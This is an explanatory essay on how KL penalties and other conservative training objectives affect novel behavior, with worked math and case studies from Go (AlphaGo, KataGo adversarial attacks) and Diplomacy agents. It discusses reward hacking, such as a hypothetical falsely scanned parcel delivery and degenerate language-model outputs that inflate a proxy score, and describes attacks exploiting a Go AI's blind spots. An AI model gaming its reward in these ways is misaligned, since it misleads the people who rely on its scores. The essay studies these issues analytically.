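# Do conservative alignment objectives suppress better behavior that the training data never showed?

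## How training keeps a model close to its data

A language model begins by predicting text that people wrote, and a game program may begin by copying the moves of human players. Later training raises some score, and many methods also keep the model near its starting point. These methods are conservative in that they discourage any departure from familiar behavior, whatever it achieves. This is reasonable because scores have faults, and a model that moves far from familiar behavior tends to run into them. But some departures are improvements, so a conservative method may suppress behavior that is better than anything in the data. How often that happens, and how much benefit the method brings in return, depends on the method and the task.

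A parcel company might train a program to plan its drivers' working day from years of driver logs, scoring each day by the number of parcels scanned as delivered per hour. In the logs, no driver ever parked at the edge of a dense block and served the whole block on foot with a trolley, which would save an hour of looking for parking, or scanned the entire van as delivered at eight in the morning. Both would raise the score. Nobody thought of the trolley round, and drivers avoided the false scan because they know it is cheating, but the logs contain nothing that shows this difference.

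A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation, and it is usually a neural network. The reward is the number that training raises. The company wants parcels to reach people but can only count scans, so it uses a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the designers want. An exploit is behavior that raises the proxy reward without providing that quality, such as the false scan. Many authors call this reward hacking. A novel improvement is behavior that is absent or very rare in the data and is better by the standard the designers care about, such as the trolley round. The support of a policy is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. An anchor is whatever training keeps the policy close to, whether demonstrations, human preferences or another model.

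### Three conservative pressures

The simplest way to keep a model close to its data is imitation, in which developers collect demonstrations and train the policy to give them high probability. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that it amounts to minimizing a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the demonstrations and the policy. The divergence is smallest when the policy matches the distribution of the demonstrations. The objective includes no reward, so if drivers in the demonstrations took a good route and a bad route equally often, a perfect imitator would too.

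Imitation training penalizes new behavior but does not forbid it. If a model that copies the demonstrators perfectly moves a share q of its probability to actions none of them took, its loss rises by −log(1 − q), or about 0.105 when q is 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits…* makes the general point that a divergence taken in this direction, from the data to the model, adds only a finite penalty for unsupported actions.

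*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) warns that, without further assumptions, data that never include an action cannot show whether that action is good.

After the imitation stage, developers constrain most chat models in a different way. They freeze a copy of the model, called the reference policy, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained policy drifts away from it. Lambert describes this KL penalty as the most popular form of control in training from human feedback as of 2026. It takes the divergence in the opposite direction from imitation, averaging over the policy's own outputs. An output that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference does counts as log 10, about 2.3, in that average, and one produced a thousand times as often counts as 6.9. If the policy can produce an output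 to which the reference gives zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

Pessimism is the pressure that applies when a program must learn from a fixed log and cannot try actions out. It uses a deliberately low estimate of an action's value when the log holds few examples of that action. The algorithm in Liu (2026), *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, subtracts more from the estimate as examples become scarcer, and gives a value of zero to any action that never appears. Rewards in Liu's setting are never negative, so zero is the worst possible score, and both the trolley round and the false scan would get it.

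### The objective and its solution

The KL penalty repays a closer look because its effect has an exact formula. Write y for an output, r(y) for its reward, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy. Training maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of outputs drawn from π, and β, a positive number that the developers choose, sets the strength of the penalty. Written out, the divergence is

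KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

with the sum running over all outputs. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they merge into one sum:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantity in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Let Z be its total over all outputs, and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

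Putting this back into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*)

The term with Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Therefore π\* is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form.

To get the new policy, we multiply the reference policy's probability for each output by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". With a large β, this policy stays close to the reference, but as β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward.

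An output that the reference policy never produces stays at zero probability however high its reward, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was. This is because the multiplier is at most exp(R/β), and dividing by Z cannot increase it, since Z is at least 1 when no multiplier is below 1. For a task with many steps, R is the largest total reward over the whole task. Liu notes that this version of the bound holds when each action has a predictable result, as in writing text one token at a time, but fails when the outcome is partly chance.

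Training also cannot make any output less likely by more than the same factor, so the penalty preserves some of the reference policy's bad behavior along with the good.

### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose a model's ordinary answers to a question earn a reward of 0. A better answer earns 1, but the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The formula then gives these final probabilities.

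| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Final probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | about 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the better answer from rare to nearly certain, because the multiplier grows exponentially as β shrinks. By a rough calculation, the penalty and the gain in reward balance at β ≈ 0.072. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8, from the reference, so its penalty would be 13.8β and its gain in reward would be 1.

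The even point depends on how rare the better answer is, but developers normally set one β for all questions. At β = 0.1, a correct answer that the reference policy already gives half the time rises above 99.99%, while the one-in-a-million answer reaches only 2%. A penalty that does little harm on ordinary questions can therefore keep the model from learning better answers that the reference policy almost never gives, and this would barely affect average scores.

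Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the reward term does not account for difficulty. Raising a success rate from near zero to 10% adds exactly as much reward as raising it from 90% to 100%. The divergence penalty, however, is larger when the successful behavior was nearly absent beforehand. By Dymetman's formula for the smallest divergence needed to reach a given success rate, going from one in a million to 10% requires a divergence of about 1.06, about ten times the 0.105 required to go from 90% to 100%.

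### An exploit of the same rarity

Suppose the example also includes an exploit with the same proxy reward as the better answer, 1, and the same reference probability, one in a million. The formula uses nothing else about either output, so it gives them equal probability. Each ends at about 2% when β = 0.1 and at about half when β = 0.05. At the lower β, ordinary answers almost disappear and the proxy reward is close to perfect, but half of the outputs are worthless.

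No choice of β helps here, because outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. An exploit that starts out ten times as common as the improvement stays ten times as common after training. If the exploit scores slightly higher, its relative probability rises, and a weaker penalty raises it further. With equal starting probabilities and proxy rewards of 1.1 for the exploit and 1 for the improvement, the exploit ends up 2.7 times as likely as the improvement at β = 0.1 and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.05.

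The penalty depends on how rare an output is and how it scores, not on the reasons for either. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the constraint reduces capability because it is "agnostic to the correctness of the reasoning path" and so also penalizes a model for growing confident in correct answers.

The penalty can help prevent exploits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues on statistical grounds that a score learned from human judgments is most reliable on outputs like those people judged, and the penalty keeps the policy near such outputs. Lambert's examples of what happens otherwise include endless repetition, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. A reference policy seldom produces such text and often produces decent answers, so a moderate penalty can block the exploits while still allowing the decent answers. This works only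 if good answers are common in the reference policy and exploits are rare. When good answers are also rare, the penalty can block them too.

Weakening the penalty does not reliably allow new behavior. The formula describes the best policy among all conceivable ones, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives a toy example with 27 possible three-symbol sequences, of which the nine that begin and end with the same symbol earn a reward of 1. With a small β, and so a weak penalty, the ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine. The model in the experiment could not link the last symbol to the first, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, 000. The other correct sequences, whether common or rare, practically disappeared. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction for larger models, not a theorem about them, but it is a reason to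 doubt that lowering β simply trades caution for discovery.

### Behavior that training never samples

The limit described so far comes from the objective, and even a perfect optimizer would stop at π\*. In practice, sampling limits training well before that point. Training draws outputs from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well. An output that is never sampled is never scored, so training cannot reinforce it directly, whatever β is.

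For language models, this practical limit matters more than the rule about zeros. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last step of such a model gives every possible token some positive probability. Its support, in the strict sense, therefore includes every text that its rules of generation permit, even a proof that no one has written. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For the one-in-a-million answer and 8,192 attempts, that is about 0.8%. Wu and colleagues also calculate that 8,192 attempts without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700. Such a test therefore cannot distinguish a model that almost never succeeds from one that never can.

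Real training runs draw far fewer samples per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first stage of reinforcement learning with 16 outputs for each question and 32 questions in each step. If every question had a better answer that the model produced once in a million samples, one such answer would turn up about every 1,950 steps. The KL penalty constrained that run far less than sampling did, because its coefficient was only 0.001. If that coefficient is β and the top reward is 1, the objective would allow an output's probability to grow by a factor of exp(1000), a number with 435 digits.

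DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which loosens the objective further. If training reached the ideal solution each time, every new round would multiply each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) again, before normalization, so two rounds at β = 0.1 would equal one round at β = 0.05. In the worked example, the second round would raise the better answer's probability from 2% to 99.8%, and it would raise an equally rare exploit with the same reward by just as much.

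*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of language-model training, that a better search method can reduce the feedback needed but cannot avoid the computation. The paper measures coverage, or how well the reference policy represents the behavior to be learned, by the largest ratio between an output's probability under π\* and its probability under π_ref. This is roughly how many outputs one must draw from the reference before a high reward appears by chance. In the worked example, it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.05. Methods that deliberately seek out informative answers can use much less feedback than that. However, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm in their model must draw grows at least with the coverage ratio or with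 exp(R/β), whichever is smaller.

Their result concerns the worst case. The one-in-a-million example treats each output separately, but a trained network uses the same parameters for all outputs, so reinforcing one successful argument can raise the probability of similar arguments that training has never sampled. Wu and colleagues allow for this when they describe correct answers moving from negligible to observable probability during training, even though the set of outputs with nonzero probability stays the same. The formula for π\* can't be used to predict how large such shifts will be, so this requires experiments.

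The two limits call for different remedies. If the objective is the limit, a developer can lower β or update the reference policy. Weakening the penalty helps little when the limit is sampling, which calls for more attempts, easier intermediate problems or a better starting model. Many developers have dropped the penalty, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, among those trained without it. The starting point still constrains these models because reinforcement learning learns from the policy's own samples. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning tended to reach the policies closest to the original model among those that solve a new task.

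The most direct evidence of the penalty's drawbacks in Lambert's survey comes from TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert helped to develop. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. The penalty could have lowered the reward by suppressing real improvements or by suppressing exploits, and one cannot tell which from the reward alone.

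## Go: programs trained on human games and programs trained without them

Go is an unusually clear example of what can happen when developers remove a human anchor, because they have trained strong programs both with and without human games, and the rules determine who wins. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and became much stronger.

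### A human prior in the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), describes the two networks used by the 2016 program. A policy network gave every move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. During a game, the program simulated many continuations, using the policy network to favor likely moves. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and fast playouts to the end of the game.

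At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average result in the simulations so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c·P·√(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Here P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move. "Visits" is the number of simulations that have followed this move, "total visits" is the number that have followed any move from the position, and c is a constant. The formula is AlphaGo Zero's version, and Silver and colleagues call that program's selection step almost identical to the earlier program's.

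In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Suppose a move has that probability, 0.0001, as its prior, and the search has run 1,600 simulations without trying it, the number AlphaGo Zero ran for each move in self-play. The move's bonus is then c × 0.0001 × 40, or 0.004c. A conventional move with a prior of 0.3 and 480 visits still has a bonus of about 0.025c, six times as much. The search will therefore keep examining the conventional move unless its results are worse than the value the program assumes for an untried move.

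As the search continues, the untried move's bonus grows and the conventional move's bonus shrinks. If all moves looked equally good, the search would visit them roughly in proportion to their priors, and it would first try the one-in-ten-thousand move after about 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so at that speed this would take about 2.5 seconds. It takes longer when familiar moves look good. AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a starting value of 0, halfway between a certain loss and a certain win. If the familiar moves average 0.1 on this scale and c is 1, the search tries the unusual move only after about a million simulations, or about four minutes.

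Once the search has tried a move, the results begin to count, and after many visits the search bonus becomes negligible. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome so low a prior. The human prior delayed unusual moves, but enough search could overcome the delay. In this respect the prior is a weaker constraint than the KL penalty, which still penalizes a rare output however well the trainer knows its reward.

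### The same network with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played against itself. It searched before each move, then trained its network to predict the winner and to match the share of search visits each move received. The result of one search thus becomes the prior for later ones. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 does well in the search, it starts the next round with a higher prior, and no fixed reference policy pulls it back down.

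DeepMind also made the search consider unlikely moves. In self-play, a quarter of the prior for the program's next move came from random noise that strongly favored a few moves at a time. If the noise gave one-fifth of its weight to the move in the example above, the prior would rise from 0.01% to about 5%, and the bonus after 1,600 simulations would rise from 0.004c to 2c. The search could still reject the move after considering it. DeepMind used a new version of the network to generate further games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

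To measure what human data contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves in a collection of amateur games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's table, although a sentence in the main text reverses this ranking.

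This comparison is between a program trained by self-play and one trained only to imitate amateurs. It does not measure how well a program does when it starts from human games and then improves through self-play. It also does not settle when an imitator can outplay the people it learned from. Chess models trained only on game transcripts provide more direct evidence on that question.

AlphaGo Zero's best-known result is its 100–0 win, after three days of training, over the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. This result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of layer added more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and that merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A 200-point gap corresponds to winning 75% of games, so the architecture alone could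 explain much of the score.

AlphaGo Master gives better evidence of the effect of starting from human games. It used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind first trained it on human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play clearly did not limit it to a human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held Master back somewhat, but Master also used handcrafted features and fast playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the match doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

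AlphaGo Zero's openings provide more direct evidence of new behavior. Players have long studied *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several that professionals commonly use. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one of these, an invasion at the point three lines from each edge. It later switched to a new variation, and by the end of training it favored several variants previously unknown in human play.

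### Whether professionals' play improved

A new move might succeed only because the program follows it up with superhuman accuracy. But if people play better after studying the programs, that is some evidence that the new ideas are good in themselves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

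The average score barely changed for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Over the same period, players began to depart earlier in the game from all previously recorded games. Before the programs arrived, the first move that departed from the record was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Once players could study the programs, the difference fell to 0.09 points. Until then, staying with known sequences was sensible advice on average, even though better unknown sequences existed.

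Players could have achieved this improvement by memorizing the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier recorded game. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

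Other studies also link the improvement to the programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found fewer and smaller errors across 749,190 professional moves, with the largest gains early in the game. The gain reached about two percentage points in under two years, according to the review *Computers and chess masters*. The review also describes a natural experiment in which South Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also have reduced their practice, so access to the programs may not explain the whole difference. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that professionals learned once they could see how a program evaluated its options, but not from watching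 its moves alone.

Players study self-taught programs, and another self-taught program then scores their moves. The scores in these results would therefore rise somewhat even if all such programs shared a mistake. Most of the improvement is probably real, because these programs beat people overwhelmingly, but any particular evaluation could still be wrong.

The change in style was also smaller and less sudden than the story of move 37 suggests. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. The measure compares each period with the one before, so it would fall back even if players kept the new openings. It also misses corner variations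 played later in the game. Still, Beheim's data make it hard to argue that the programs overturned human opening play.

Part of the change in style came before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Positions became more interdependent, and so more like those of strong programs. The rise began around 2008, when the programs in use were much weaker, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo may have accelerated this trend.

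### What the rules compute

Training without human games could work in Go because the proxy reward and the true objective are nearly the same. At the end of a game, a scoring program applies the rules and returns +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Unlike the parcel company's count of scans, this score can't be raised without winning more games. If a bizarre move leads to more wins, it is a better move. The opponent also benefits from refuting a bad move, which is not always true in games that need cooperation, such as Diplomacy.

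Even in Go, scoring involves a choice of rules. Human rules give no clear score when play stops before the borders are settled, so DeepMind used the computer-friendly Tromp-Taylor rules during training. It used the Chinese rules for matches. The two sets of rules usually give the same result when a game is properly finished.

The gap between winning a game and playing well is larger. The rules determine exactly who won a game, but nobody can compute how a program would do against every possible opponent, and self-play tests it only against versions of itself. A program trained with an exact reward can therefore still misjudge positions that its own games never reach.

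### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions by training programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Each attacking program played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program assumes its opponent plays as it does. Because it started from random weights, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as its win rate rose.

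Their first successful attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and left a few scattered stones in the area that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo then passed as though the game were decided, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker's scattered stones prevented KataGo from counting that area. KataGo misjudged the result even though it had trained under exactly those rules.

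Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it would not pass while the outcome could still change, and they trained another attacker. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. Against the modified KataGo, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unmodified version, it won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without help from a computer.

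The attackers play Go badly and lose to amateurs. KataGo remains extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, reputedly the world's best player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he needed a two-stone head start, according to Cheon (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin went on to win the three-game series 2–1 by avoiding fights and securing territory, as Seoul Shinmun reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

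The attacker's reward was as exact as AlphaGo Zero's, since the same kind of rules decided who had won. Yet AlphaGo Zero learned strategies that beat several strong programs, while the attacker learned one that works against KataGo and its relatives and fails against an amateur. The ring strategy is a real discovery about how to beat one frozen opponent, but it is an exploit when judged as a way of playing Go well. Distinguishing an exploit from good play requires testing against a range of opponents, because the score from training against one opponent measures only how well the strategy beats that opponent.

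It is far from certain that a human anchor would have protected KataGo. A strategy that loses to amateurs has little reason to appear in experts' games, so a network trained to copy those games might have had no examples of the danger either. People easily learn to handle the ring because they can reason about the threat once someone shows it to them, but a record of their past moves may not contain that reasoning.

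### Defenses that new attacks defeated

KataGo's developer responded by adding the missing positions to its training. From December 2022, a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, began from handwritten positions based on the ring attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained attackers further against the improved networks. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 simulations per move. A different attack won 91% at 512 simulations. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

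The developer added examples of both to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried to prepare KataGo for possible attacks in advance. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 simulations per move, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 simulations after using less than 5% of the defender's training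 computation. The training made attacks harder when KataGo searched more, but KataGo did not learn to recognize the danger in general. The attackers' rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, and people find these variants about equally easy to handle.

A third defense used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining small local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans much of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues, who relied on KataGo as their judge, still listed as a limitation that certain group shapes can systematically mislead neural networks.

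Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because the convolutional design has been ruled out. If both players in a training game misjudge a ring in the same way, neither will try to capture it, and the result will not correct the error. This explanation rests on elimination. Testing it directly would require training a program against opponents that differ from it much more than its past versions do.

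## Diplomacy: when staying close to human play makes an agent better

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who need each other's help to advance, so the value of a move often depends on what another player is about to do. A Go program, by contrast, can ignore what its opponent expects, because a move that wins against every reply is good. In a 2022 Diplomacy tournament, a program anchored to human games earned the highest rating, and one trained entirely by self-play came 32nd out of 43.

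The board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. On each turn, all players write orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support. In the "no-press" version used in these experiments, players can't send messages, so they can propose alliances only through their orders. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centers, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

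Suppose France orders an army in Burgundy to support a German move from the Ruhr into Belgium. The two armies attack together if Germany makes that move, but the French order achieves nothing if Germany moves to Holland instead. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that an order and its support must match exactly, so a choice that works when all the players make it can fail among players who make a different one. If a share p of German players choose Belgium, the rest choose Holland, and a match is worth 1 point, then supporting Belgium is worth p on average and supporting Holland is worth 1 − p. France can't work out p from the rules, so it has to know how people play.

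### Self-play with two players and with seven

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to a strategy that is safe against any opponent. If the game is balanced, a player using it does not lose on average. There may be several such strategies, but they all guarantee the same average result, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. This guarantee applies to the end point of ideal training, and KataGo's defeats show that a real program can be superhuman and still fall well short of it.

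Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the guarantee no longer holds when a game involves cooperation, even with unlimited computation. For example, if two programs learned a cooperative game only by playing each other, and could exchange free-form messages, they would almost certainly not end up using English.

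The 2021 paper tested both situations with DORA, a program that Facebook's AI lab trained without any human games. The two-player version, France against Austria, uses the full map and nearly all the rules. Its main difficulty is the number of possible actions. In one game, only two of the more than four million legal sets of orders would have let Austria dislodge a French army. DORA considered neither, but human players quickly saw the threat. During training, DORA could evaluate only about a thousand new sets of orders at a time.

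DORA solved this by searching near actions that already looked good. It took such an action, picked a place on the map, gave new random orders to the units around it, and kept the best result if it was a clear improvement. The final version learned the Austrian attack. In a test, this local search added about 100 Elo points, while sampling random legal actions added about 30. This is one way to get around the sampling limit described earlier without human examples.

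DORA then played 26 games against five leading players of the two-player version, including the one ranked first. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was superhuman, but a program trained specifically to exploit it beat it in 90.5% of games.

The results were very different with seven players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, scored 11.0%, which is below an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, though it should have done well if DORA were simply the weaker player. DORA also did poorly among six copies of a DORA from a separate training run, scoring 7.5% or 3.2% depending on which of the two was alone. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled on its own way of playing, which worked well only among players who shared it.

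### Anchoring a search to human games

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that keeps a search close to human play. They first train a policy, π_human, to imitate people. During a game, the search assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximize

u − λ·KL(π‖π_human)

where u is the player's expected score given what the others do, and λ sets how much it costs to depart from human play. This is the KL penalty from the first section, with λ in place of β. Here, however, an action's score depends on the other players, who are adjusting their policies too, so applying the earlier formula once is not enough. The search therefore runs many rounds. In each one, every player samples an action from their current policy, the program updates each action's average score, and the policies shift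 toward actions that have done well.

As with β, a large λ keeps each player close to the human imitator, and a small λ makes the player's choices depend mostly on the score. If the imitator gives one action a probability of one in a million and another a probability close to 1, then by the earlier formula the two become equally likely when the rare action's expected score is higher by 13.8λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 1.38, more than a whole game is worth, so the rare action can never become as likely as the other. At λ = 0.01 it needs an advantage of about 14 percentage points, and at λ = 0.0001 only about 0.14 percentage points.

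Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six agents that imitated human play. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders. A mild penalty therefore improved play. If the search had judged every option correctly, ruling out options could not have helped. The penalty probably helped because it let the search predict the other players' moves better.

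The 2022 version, DiL-piKL, sets λ separately for predicting how people play and for choosing the agent's own action. People vary in how much they rely on habit or calculation, so the search draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. The agent then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses higher values to play more varied and human-like openings. After that, the penalty barely restricts the agent's choice among the candidate actions, and the human data mainly help it predict the other players.

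A simpler approach would be to train the agent to do as well as possible against a fixed imitator. But the imitator only approximates real people, and training can exploit that. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent may find odd actions that make its simulated partner play better but would only confuse a person. Imitators also make more serious mistakes than strong players do, so an agent trained against them can learn to rely on blunders that people won't make.

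### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in both training and play to build two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. The High version trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the Low version with 0.0001 and 0.1. The researchers entered both in a 200-game tournament with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained as a best response to imitated humans. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

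| Participant | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games, and each margin is one standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament neither conclusively shows that Diplodocus outperforms the best people nor clearly separates it from BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

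A larger test among programs separated the agents more clearly. Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of about one point. However, five of the eight standard opponents also used DiL-piKL search, which may have favored Diplodocus. DNVI, which started from networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play with no anchor to human play, scored 15% in the same test. The advantage of Diplodocus therefore did not come just from starting with human data.

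Anchoring Diplodocus to human play did not limit it to the level of the people it imitated. Its human policy was trained on about 46,000 online games, using only moves by the top half of rated players. Diplodocus outscored nearly all the players in the tournament. The organizers recruited partly from the same website, but the tournament's players were not necessarily the people Diplodocus had imitated. An earlier experiment by Jacob and colleagues compared an agent directly with its anchor. In a mixed pool of programs, their human imitator scored 7.9%, while piKL, anchored to that imitator, scored 32.9%.

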